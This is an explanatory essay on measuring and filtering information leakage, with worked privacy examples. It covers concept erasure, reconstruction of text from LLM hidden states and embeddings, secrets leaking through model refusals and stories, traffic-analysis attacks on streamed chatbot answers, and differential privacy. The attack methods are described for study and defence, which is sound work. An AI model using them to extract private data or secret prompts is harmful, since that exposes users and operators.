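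The funnel is also difficult to solve because it isn't a convex problem, so a search can get stuck at a poor solution. Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed a procedure that starts by sending X unchanged. It then repeatedly merges two messages into one, choosing the pair whose merger reduces leakage the most, and stops when any further merger would remove too much information about X. Because the procedure only looks one merger ahead, the final filter may not be the best overall.

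Mutual information close enough to zero protects against every kind of guess, even though it can be a misleading measure of leakage, as the access code example showed. Makhdoumi and colleagues proved that if an attacker's loss from a wrong inference is never more than L, seeing the message lowers the average loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(S;M), with information in nats. Because of the square root, the leakage must be very small to give a strong guarantee. For the bound to guarantee that an attacker's chance of a right guess rises by no more than one percentage point, the leakage must be at most 0.0000125 nats.

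### The least that a useful message reveals

Suppose that M determines Y, so the planner can always tell from the message whether the meeting has to move. Adding Y to the message then changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

I(S;M) = I(S;M,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S;M|Y) ≥ I(S;Y).

The message must therefore reveal at least as much about S as Y does. The other term, I(S;M|Y), measures what the message reveals about S beyond that, and a filter can remove only this part without harming the planner. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls inferring S from Y alone *imputation* and the additional disclosure *conditional leakage*.

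The 100 emails about meetings can show the size of each part. Suppose that 12 of the senders are having medical treatment, again with invented figures:

| | In treatment | Not in treatment | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meeting has to move | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Meeting stands | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Learning that a meeting has to move raises the chance that its sender is in treatment from 12% to 40%, while learning that it can stay as scheduled lowers the chance to 5%. On average, a correct "yes" or "no" about whether the meeting has to move reveals 0.11 bits about treatment. A summary that always states whether the sender is in treatment reveals all 0.53 bits. A filter can therefore remove 0.42 bits, but the other 0.11 remain as long as the planner always gets the right answer.

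Leakage can be lower if the planner can work with some wrong reports. The reader model in the first example was wrong about 10 emails in 100. If those mistakes were unrelated to treatment, its reports would reveal about 0.05 bits, roughly half as much as correct answers do.

Sometimes a message can be informative without revealing anything about the secret, which *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls *perfect privacy*. If people in treatment are as likely as others to write on any given day, a filter can pass on the day an email arrived. But that day doesn't tell the planner whether to move the meeting. When Y and S are related, any message that determines Y reveals something about S.

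### Training an encoder against an adversary

In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities that link emails, meetings and treatment, so engineers train filters on examples. In *adversarial removal*, an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, which two other networks take as input. One performs the useful task, and the other, the adversary, predicts S. Training adjusts the adversary to predict S better, and adjusts the encoder to help the first network and make the adversary fail.

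In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this method on tweets. The useful task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and the secret was the author's race, gender or age. Each secret had two equally common values, so guessing would be right half the time. The race labels came from a program that used the tweet's words and the author's location, so they partly record dialect.

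For race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy during training fell to 49.0%, which suggested that the encoder had removed the information. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it was right 56.0% of the time. On tweets that the encoder had never seen, it reached 59.7%. Other combinations of task and secret gave similar results:

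| Task and secret | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training adversary scored about 50% in every row of the last column. That score was a misleading guide to what other predictors could do, because the encoder had learned to defeat that particular network with the weights it had at each moment. The attacker could learn from a fixed encoder and find patterns that the adversary had missed.

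Stronger adversaries didn't solve the problem. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race and sentiment to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Attackers also beat chance on the tweets the encoder had trained on, so overfitting doesn't explain the problem. Rare words seem to have been part of the cause. They appeared more often in the tweets attackers consistently got right, perhaps because the encoder had seen too few examples to learn to hide them.

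### Erasing a direction from an embedding

Linear concept erasure offers a proof where adversarial removal offers only a test, but the proof covers a narrower class of receivers. A linear predictor gives each number in an embedding a weight and adds the results. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no such predictor can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average embedding is the same for every value of S:

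E[M|S=1] = E[M|S=0].

The guarantee holds for every convex loss, including log-loss. For these losses, replacing each embedding with its group's average never raises a linear predictor's average loss. If the groups have the same average, the predictor then makes one constant guess for everyone.

LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the embeddings, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

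r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average embedding. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with S, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a secret with two values, this removes a single direction.

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. Linear predictors could then identify gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier also became less biased, with the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their real profession shrinking from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap grew back to 0.158, so erasing gender for linear predictors did not make decisions about profession independent of gender.

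Part of the reason may be that equal averages overall don't imply equal averages within each profession. He, Li and colleagues proved that, when the task and the secret are related, the two requirements conflict. The proof is short for the meeting example. Suppose that, among emails with the same answer about the meeting, treatment makes no difference to the average embedding. Call that average m₁ when the meeting moves and m₀ when it stands. Then

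E[M|S=1] − E[M|S=0] = (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀),

where π₁ is the share of senders in treatment whose meeting has to move, and π₀ is the share among the others. These are 8/12 and 12/88, so they differ by 0.53. The overall averages can match only if m₁ = m₀, which would leave a linear planner with no information about the meeting.

An embedding that keeps the task and still passes the overall test must therefore reveal S within each group. If the embedding is a single number that is 1 higher when a meeting has to move, treatment must lower that number by 0.53 for the averages with and without treatment to match. Anyone who already has the information about whether the meeting moves, as the planner does, can then use the lower numbers to infer treatment.

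He, Li and colleagues found this kind of leakage in practice. They applied LEACE to embeddings of chest X-rays that a hospital might share for detecting a collapsed lung. They wanted to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a treatment closely associated with that diagnosis. An attack on the filtered embeddings did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which an auditor could mistake for success. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube. They found the same leakage in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

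TC-LEACE, an alternative to LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis but leaves in whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the secret. On the X-rays, linear predictors regained most of the accuracy on the medical task that they had lost with LEACE, with about the same leakage within each diagnosis. TC-LEACE needs examples labelled with both the diagnosis and the secret.

### Predictors that are not linear

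None of these guarantees covers a predictor that can combine numbers in other ways. Suppose an embedding contains a number that is 0 for everyone who isn't in treatment and either −1 or 1, equally often, for everyone who is. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the number unchanged. The number would then give a linear receiver no usable information about who is in treatment, but a slightly more flexible receiver could square it and tell exactly who is.

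Newer methods try to make the groups match in more than their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection that brings the groups' whole distributions of embeddings together, and describe non-linear erasure as largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much information about the erased concept remained after five earlier methods, not including LEACE. They tried to recover the concept from BERT embeddings with several non-linear predictors and used the result from the most accurate one. Even after the best of the earlier methods, its accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had extra training for the task.

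Their own method, Obliviator, reduced the strongest attacker's accuracy to near chance. It minimises a measure of statistical dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only when the embedding and the secret are independent. When given labels for the useful task, it erased race from tweets with little loss of accuracy on sentiment or mentions. It lost more accuracy without those labels, or when the sample linked race and sentiment unusually strongly.

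These results are encouraging, but Elazar and Goldberg's warning still applies. Obliviator estimates dependence from a finite sample, and the evidence that it works is that the attackers Akbari and colleagues chose failed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also describes the guarantees of earlier non-linear methods as limited. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear predictor without damaging the rest of the embedding, unless the designer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an embedding could hold the secret in encrypted form.

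### Race in medical images

A fact is especially hard to remove when people don't know which features reveal it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which doctors cannot do by looking at the scans. They measured the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a given racial group than to a random patient outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. This probability was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

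Obvious clues explained little of the models' ability to recognise race. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and the pattern of disease and breast density each scored 0.61. Gichoya and colleagues also filtered the images to remove either fine detail or broad shapes, and models could still recognise race from what remained, even in images too degraded for a person to interpret. The information was spread across different levels of detail, so a simple filter could not remove it.

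Lotter (2024) later found that some of the signal comes from how technicians take and process the X-rays. Standardising those steps might therefore remove part of it. People can't confirm that the signal is gone by looking at a degraded image, because a model may still detect it.

### Anonymised text

Text has the same problem. After a tool deletes names and addresses, the remaining words can still reveal where a person lives or what they do. The tweets Elazar and Goldberg studied rarely stated the writer's race, but a network trained directly on the text predicted the race label correctly 83.9% of the time.

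Language models can make such inferences without special training. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave several models the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The models' first guesses were correct up to 85% of the time, and ordinary anonymisation tools did not reliably prevent these inferences. For example, a mention of a local type of road junction can identify a city that the writer never names.

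In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025), Staab and colleagues used the same ability for defence. They had a model infer a text's author's attributes and explain its reasoning, then had the passages that revealed those attributes rewritten. Repeating these steps removes clues that a list of forbidden words would miss. However, the method resembles adversarial removal and has the same weakness. When the model can no longer infer the attributes, another model or a reader who knows the author may still be able to.

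In the email assistant example, a phrase such as "I'll be back on my feet by Friday" could hint at the operation without mentioning it. An anonymiser that deleted this phrase would also remove the new meeting date, unless it rewrote the sentence.

### Hidden states that identify their input

Instead of editing a text, a system can pass on the numbers that a model computes from it. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, in theory, these numbers almost always keep all the information in the text. They may therefore be an unsafe substitute for the text, even though a person can't read them.

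The proof concerns the *transformer*, the standard design for language models. A transformer divides a text into tokens and computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token at each of its layers. Nikolaou and colleagues considered the final state of the last token. They showed that two different prompts almost surely lead to two different states, in four steps:

1. Take any two prompts and measure the distance between their final states. This distance depends on the model's weights, and its square is a very smooth function of them, of a kind that mathematicians call real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve drawn on a page has no area.
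2. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that make the model copy information from the first token where the prompts differ.
3. A model's starting weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, so the probability that they fall in a set with no volume is zero.
4. A step of training moves and stretches regions of possible weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. The result therefore still holds after any finite number of steps.

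There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the conclusion holds for all pairs of prompts at once. An engineer could still build a model for which it fails, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the limit from message size applies again. A state made of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can need 17 bits, so such a state cannot distinguish all possible prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens. But most of those prompts are gibberish, and real documents might still almost never share a state.

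Nikolaou and colleagues looked for different prompts that produce the same final state in six language models. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models, and none matched. Storing the weights of several models at lower precision didn't produce any matches either.

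### From hidden states back to text

A unique state identifies the prompt in principle, but an attacker still has to find that prompt. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this for an attacker who has the model's weights and every token's hidden state at one layer. Each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the attacker can try possible first tokens until one produces the first state, keep that token, and move on to the second. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, while testing whole prompts could take 50,000²⁰.

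The SIPIT algorithm exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. Some of the prompts were random sequences, so it wasn't relying on what people usually write. Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient method for recovering a prompt from its final state alone.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied where such attacks go wrong. Their method adjusts an imaginary token, which can lie anywhere between the real ones, until it produces nearly the right hidden state, then chooses a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT recovered 100 out of 100 texts of the same kind and was far faster.

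The mistakes were mostly in words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings are close to many others. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover. An imperfect reconstruction may therefore contain every sensitive detail and miss only a few small words. The attacker can also check the result without the original text by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the states. The accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct reconstructions than for incorrect ones.

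Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating hidden states from the last layer as no less sensitive than the text itself. They experimented on one small, old model with very short texts and tested no defences. Adding noise, as in differential privacy, might make the text harder to recover, but it would also make the states less useful.

A single embedding of a whole passage gives an attacker less information than a state for every token, but it can still be enough to recover the text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a text from its embedding, embed the guess, and correct the guess using the difference between the two embeddings. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. If the company replaced its log of email summaries with embeddings, a person who opened the log would see only numbers, but someone with a model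 that turns those embeddings back into text might be able to read about the operation.

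## What does a refusal or redaction reveal?

A summary can omit the colleague's operation and still reveal that the colleague has a medical reason for moving a meeting. Suppose the reader model normally passes on people's reasons for moving a meeting, but writes "reason removed" when the reason is medical. A planner with access to this rule can infer a medical reason from the marker.

The marker, or its absence, is part of the message. Let R record whether the message M contains one. Anyone who has M can work out R, so the data processing inequality gives

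I(S;R) ≤ I(S;M).

However carefully the reader model words the rest of the summary, the leakage about S cannot fall below what R reveals by itself.

### Redacting harmless records

Take a condition that affects 1% of patients. If a hospital redacts a record only when the patient has the condition, every redaction proves that the patient has it. If the hospital also redacts 9% of the other records at random, Bayes's rule gives

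P(condition | redaction) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 10%.

More random redactions lower the figure further, at a growing cost:

| Other records the hospital redacts | Chance of the condition, given a redaction | Harmless redactions per 10,000 records |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 9% | 10% | 891 |
| 50% | 2% | 4,950 |
| All | 1% | 9,900 |

A redaction reveals something in every row except the last, where it is equally likely with and without the condition. In the other rows, an unredacted record also proves that the patient doesn't have the condition. That matters little when 99% of patients don't have it, but it would matter for a condition that affected half of them.

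With 9% random redactions, min-entropy leakage is zero, because the best guess about every patient is still that the condition is absent. But a redaction makes the condition ten times as likely, and an insurer may act on that. The hospital also has to draw at random once per record and keep the result. If it drew again for each request, someone could tell the two groups apart by making repeated requests.

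### Refusals that the receiver could predict

Databases that answer questions about groups face the same problem when they must protect individuals. Such a database may use an auditor, a program that checks each question and either answers or refuses. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) gives a condition under which the auditor's refusals reveal nothing.

Suppose the planner can query the company's leave records. It asks for the largest number of sick days that Ann, Ben or Carla took last year, and the answer is 9. It then asks for the largest number that Ann or Ben took. If the answer is 9 again, the planner still can't tell who took 9 days. If the answer is 6, Carla must have taken 9.

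An auditor might look up the second answer and refuse to give it only if it would expose someone. A planner that knows this rule can then infer from the refusal that Carla took nine days, which is the fact the auditor was trying to protect.

A *simulatable* auditor decides without using the hidden records. It looks only at the questions and the earlier answers, and refuses if any possible answer to the new question would expose someone. The planner has the same questions and answers, so it could run the same check and predict the refusal. If D is the database and H is the history, including the new question, then

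I(D;R|H) = 0.

But the simulatable auditor must also refuse when the true answer would have been harmless. If Ann, Ben and Carla are equally likely to have taken the most sick days, with no ties, the first auditor refuses the second question one time in three. The simulatable auditor refuses it every time, though the true answer would have been harmless in two out of three cases.

How much an auditor has to refuse depends heavily on the kind of question. If the planner asks for the total for all three people and then for Ann and Ben, subtraction gives Carla's number whatever the records contain. An auditor can therefore refuse the second total without consulting the records and without refusing more than necessary. This assumes that the numbers could take any value. Sick days can't be negative, so a total of zero would reveal everyone's number. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards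 Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that an auditor of totals needs few refusals on large databases.

Simulatability prevents only the refusals from revealing information. The answers still reveal some, and the first one already showed that none of the three took more than nine sick days.

### When a language model does the refusing

A language model's refusals follow no written rule, and the model usually has the secret in its context when it refuses. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examined 895 attempts to get models to disclose a protected value that they had already read. The value appeared in 52 of the final answers, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted it. A monitor that counted refusals as safe would have missed more than half of the leaks.

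A response can reveal information about a secret without quoting it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a behaviour in one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, that could let an attacker use its responses as clues to a hidden code.

Avoiding a subject can also affect the rest of a text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote short stories while hiding a secret word. The word never appeared, but a second model could often identify it from the story. One model told to hide "patience" wrote about a furious day trader smashing furniture. This leakage occurred in models with 12 billion or more parameters but not in those with 3 and 8 billion, perhaps because the larger models were better at steering away from the word.

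*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found recoverable traces of a secret code in the ordinary answers of some recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Programs trained to recover the code stopped improving after 200 to 400 example secrets. This suggests that the programs were limited by how much information the answers contained rather than by a lack of training.

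### Filters that depend on other people's data

Some filters decide how to treat one person's data based on what other people have supplied. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this dependence can expose the data the filters are meant to protect. A *side channel* is a way a system leaks information other than through its intended output.

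Deduplication is a filter that removes repeated examples from training data. Developers use it partly for privacy, because models tend to memorise text or images that appear many times in the data. But if the filter deletes every copy of a repeated image, one person's image determines whether other copies survive. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an attacker who could add an image to the training data and then query the finished model. With deduplication, the attacker identified 98% of the targeted images that were in the data, with one false alarm per 10,000 images that were not. The best attack without deduplication identified about 6%.

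Deduplication also undermined the guarantee of *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome. A privacy budget of ε limits the change to a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. Debenedetti and colleagues trained models with stated budgets of 1, 1.5 and 3, and estimated that the real budgets were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. For the first model, that raises the limit from a factor of about 2.7 to at least 1,800.

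The proof behind the stated budget was correct, but it applied to the data after deduplication. Two collections that differed in one image before the filter could differ in 256 images after it, but the proof covered a difference of only one. A valid guarantee would have to account for the filter.

Output filters can also leak information. Some systems stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. Any text such a system produces was not in that data, and a conspicuous failure to produce an obvious continuation suggests that the continuation was in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues observed when GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, could reproduce code from a public project, and inferred that its training data ended in October 2021.

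They also simulated a filter for GPT-Neo, an early open model. The filter's list of forbidden text included 1,000 private cryptographic keys. They recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter's behaviour, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The model had never seen the keys, so all of the information came from the filter meant to keep them private.

A third filter protected an image classifier from attackers who send many slightly altered versions of one picture. It rejected any picture that closely resembled an earlier one from any user, so a rejection revealed that someone else had probably sent the same picture or a similar one. In a test with 1,000 pictures that users had sent and 1,000 that they hadn't, this signal was right every time. Keeping a separate history for each user would stop the leak, but an attacker could then avoid detection by using several accounts.

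These older experiments used small image classifiers, GPT-Neo and an early version of Copilot, so their success rates are weak evidence about current products. However, the dependence between people's data doesn't come from a model's age or size, and a newer system with the same kind of filter would need its own test. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because leaving repeated data in place is a greater privacy risk.

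### Length and timing

Encryption is also a filter, and it leaves a good deal visible. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, hides the content of a message but adds only a fixed amount to its length. Language-model services often stream an answer a few tokens at a time, and *NetEcho* (2025) explains that the length of each encrypted packet can then reveal the length of the token or tokens inside it. An observer on the network, such as an internet provider, also sees when each packet arrives.

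In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) measured how much packet lengths and timing reveal about the subject of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to identify the money laundering conversations from the packet data. The classifiers' scores combined the share of those conversations they found with the share of their flags that were correct, with 100% being perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71% for the least exposed model.

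McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for a case where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. The test was too small to confirm this, because even with no false alarms on 11,700 unrelated questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 4,000. At that rate, only about 7% of the observer's alarms would be right, for the same reason that most redacted records in the hospital example belong to healthy patients. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading. They tested only one topic, but they also found that classifiers improved with more training data.

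Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, extended the measurements to the identity of the model and to teams of agents. From encrypted traffic alone, a classifier could do the following:

| What the classifier identified | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which of 10 models was answering | 97.7% | 10% |
| Which of 6 kinds of request the user had made | 76.7% | 16.7% |
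| Which of 10 kinds of task a team of agents was doing | up to 90.7% | 10% |

Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that the sizes of packet bursts provided 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify which of ten models was used. By Fano's inequality, an observer who knows only the burst sizes can be right at most 97% of the time. Their classifier reached 87% accuracy.

The sequence of calls that agents make can also reveal their task, because different tasks lead to different sequences. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all size information, the remaining pattern still identified a team's task 54% to 59% of the time. With sizes included, the traffic of a single agent was enough in 66% to 78% of cases. The researchers ran small open models themselves and always gave the classifier the full list of possibilities, whereas a real observer would face unfamiliar models and tasks.

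### What the remedies cost

Random padding is cheap, and several companies have adopted it. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer, as Cloudflare had done after an earlier attack. xAI and Mistral also deployed fixes in 2025, while some other providers declined to. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding and two alternatives on GPT-4o-mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

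| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Extra false packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Larger packets worked much better for most of the other models tested, but they make an answer appear in bursts. False packets keep the answer flowing but roughly double or triple the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though a score of 92.9% suggests that better attacks could still work.

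Another light defence is to reword a user's request before it reaches the model. This cut the accuracy with which Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified models from 93.2% to 69.5%. But the classifier had been trained on original requests, and an observer who trained one on reworded requests might do better. Elazar and Goldberg's newly trained attackers similarly did better than the adversary their encoder had learned to defeat during training.

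A delay can itself be a clue if engineers apply it to only part of an answer. Many services answer faster when a prompt begins like a recent one, because they can reuse earlier work, and this difference in speed can expose what another customer sent. *Mirage* (2026) points out that if a service delays only the first token to hide the difference, the following tokens pile up and arrive in a burst, which reveals the delay. Its defence instead shifts the timing of the whole visible answer, and does so only for groups of requests that look like an attack, so that ordinary users don't wait longer.

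Constant responses close the channel completely if every answer has the same length and timing. This requires padding every answer to the length of the longest and delaying it to match the slowest. If summaries average 50 words and the longest has 200, padding quadruples the amount of text sent.

Adding more randomness to decisions better hides the information behind them, but makes the decisions less useful. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, studied an auditor who chooses which organisations to inspect partly on the basis of secret reports. An inspected organisation may suspect that someone reported it. They required that one report change the probability of any pattern of inspections by at most δ. They proved that a natural method, adding randomness to each choice, can then never outperform purely random inspections by more than δ. With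 δ at 0.01, the reports would be almost useless for choosing whom to inspect with this method.

If the receiver can do without a whole category of information, withholding all of it avoids this loss, because the decision doesn't depend on the secret. The reader model could leave out the reason for every change of meeting, medical or not, and add no marker. The planner could then infer nothing from a missing reason. But it also wouldn't receive harmless reasons, such as the meeting room being closed until Thursday, and might book the same room for Wednesday.

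## How does leakage add up over many messages?

A filter can send messages that are each harmless but together reveal a secret. Suppose the secret S is 1 if the colleague is having an operation and 0 if she isn't. A program tosses a fair coin and sends the planner the result, R, as a 0 or 1. It then sends R⊕S, where ⊕ stands for *exclusive-or*, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Each message is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is, so neither alone reveals anything about the operation. But a planner that has both can compare them, and they differ exactly when the colleague is having an operation.

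The chain rule locates the leak:

I(S;M₁,M₂) = I(S;M₁) + I(S;M₂|M₁).

The first term is zero, and the last term is the full entropy of S because the first message works as a key to the second. A checker that examines each message separately would find no leakage in either, so its results put no bound on what a receiver can learn from the pair. Ordinary systems can leak information this way by accident, such as when someone subtracts one total of sick days from another and gets Carla's number.

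Adding up the separate leaks is safe if the messages are independent for someone who already knows S. In that case, I(S;M₂|M₁) is at most I(S;M₂), so the total cannot exceed the sum. Kawamoto and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they bound a whole system's leakage from that of its parts. The coin example violates the assumption, because anyone who knows S can work out the second message from the first.

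Even when the sum is a valid limit, many small leaks can add up to a large one. Suppose S is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each message contains an independent hint that is right 55% of the time. One hint reveals 0.007 bits about S. A receiver that guesses the value most hints favor is right about 84% of the time after 101 hints, and more than 99.9% of the time after 1,001.

### Reconstructing a database from its answers

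In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved that inaccurate answers don't protect a database if an attacker can collect enough of them. Suppose a company's records show whether each of 1,000 employees took medical leave. The attacker can ask how many people in any group took leave, and each answer may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, e.

Suppose first that the attacker has an answer for every possible group. It searches for any list of 1,000 yeses and noes that agrees with every answer to within e. The true list does, so the search must succeed. Some employees who took leave may be marked "no" on the attacker's list. The list's count for this group is zero, and the true count is the size of the group. Both counts are within e of the same answer, so the group contains at most 2e people. By the same argument, at most 2e people are wrongly marked "yes",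 so the list has at most 4e mistakes. If answers are wrong by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 of the 1,000 employees right.

Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack that needs only about n(log n)² random questions for n people. It recovers nearly all the records if the errors are well below √n, which is about 32 here. To prevent this, a database that answers many such questions must make its answers considerably less accurate.

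### A budget for privacy

Differential privacy, the guarantee that deduplication undermined in the image tests, turns this trade-off into a rule. Formally, a randomised procedure A has budget ε and allowance δ if

P(A(x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(A(x′) ∈ T) + δ

for any two databases x and x′ that differ by one record, and for every set T of possible outputs. To publish a count with δ = 0, a program can add a random whole number k, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). Adding or removing one record moves the true count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε.

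Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original records again. Suppose a receiver applies some function f to the output. The result falls in a set T exactly when the output falls in the set of values that f maps into T, and the definition already covers that set. The guarantee therefore holds however much computing power or side information the receiver has.

If one procedure has budget ε₁ and a second has ε₂, publishing both results has a combined budget of at most ε₁ + ε₂, and the allowances add up in the same way. The second procedure may depend on the first result, but it must stay within its own budget for every value that result could take. The exclusive-or messages don't meet this condition. Each has a budget of zero by itself, but once R is known, the second message reveals S. Each new answer therefore needs fresh noise that no earlier answer has exposed.

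Say the company sets a total budget of 1 for its leave records and divides it equally among the counts it publishes:

| Counts published | Budget for each | Typical error in each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 people |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 people |
| 100 | 0.01 | 141 people |

An error of 141 hardly matters in a count of a million people, but it makes a count for a department of 30 useless. Tighter accounting methods can reduce the noise when there are many questions. In return for the noise, someone who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a particular record is in the database can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% after reading all the counts.

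The guarantee doesn't cover facts that a reader could infer without the person's record. If the counts show that most night-shift workers took medical leave, a reader can suspect that any night-shift worker did, including one whose record the company left out. Someone with ten records has weaker protection, because removing all of them can change probabilities by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, instead of 2.7 for a single record.

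### Leakage along a chain of agents

Agents may also have secrets of their own, such as a confidential policy. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study chains in which agent i receives the previous agent's message, some task data and a secret Sᵢ, and then writes a message Oᵢ. They define the leakage of a chain of N agents as the information its final message gives about all the secrets:

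L = I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N).

Suppose each agent's message reveals at most bᵢ bits about that agent's own secret. Asif and Amiri prove that

L ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) bᵢ.

For five agents that each leak 0.1 bits, the limit is 0.1 × (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 3.1 bits. The paper interprets the powers of two as amplification, with the earliest leaks mattering most.

The proof assumes that the secrets are independent of one another and that earlier agents can influence later ones only through the messages. It therefore doesn't cover agents that share inputs, though real agents often share a user's request or a common memory. For example, if two agents both have the coin toss R, the first can send S₁⊕R and the second can XOR that message with R to recover S₁ and output it. Neither message reveals anything about the secret of the agent that sent it, so the bound would be zero, but the chain has leaked S₁ completely.

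When the assumptions do hold, the powers of two are unnecessary. Applying the chain rule from the last secret backwards gives

L = Σ I(O_N; Sᵢ | Sᵢ₊₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ Σ bᵢ.

Given the later agents' secrets, the final message depends on Sᵢ only through Oᵢ, and those secrets are independent of everything agent i used. The five agents can therefore leak at most 0.5 bits in total. The theorem gives no reason to expect leakage to grow exponentially along such a chain.

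Asif and Amiri also trained chains of small Llama and Qwen models, with and without a penalty for each agent's estimated leakage. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

| Agents | Average leakage estimate, without → with penalty | Attacks that failed | Correct answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.49 → 0.06 | 42% → 81% | 95% → 89% |
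| 3 | 0.70 → 0.08 | 33% → 78% | 93% → 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 → 0.10 | 26% → 74% | 90% → 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 → 0.14 | 21% → 70% | 87% → 81% |

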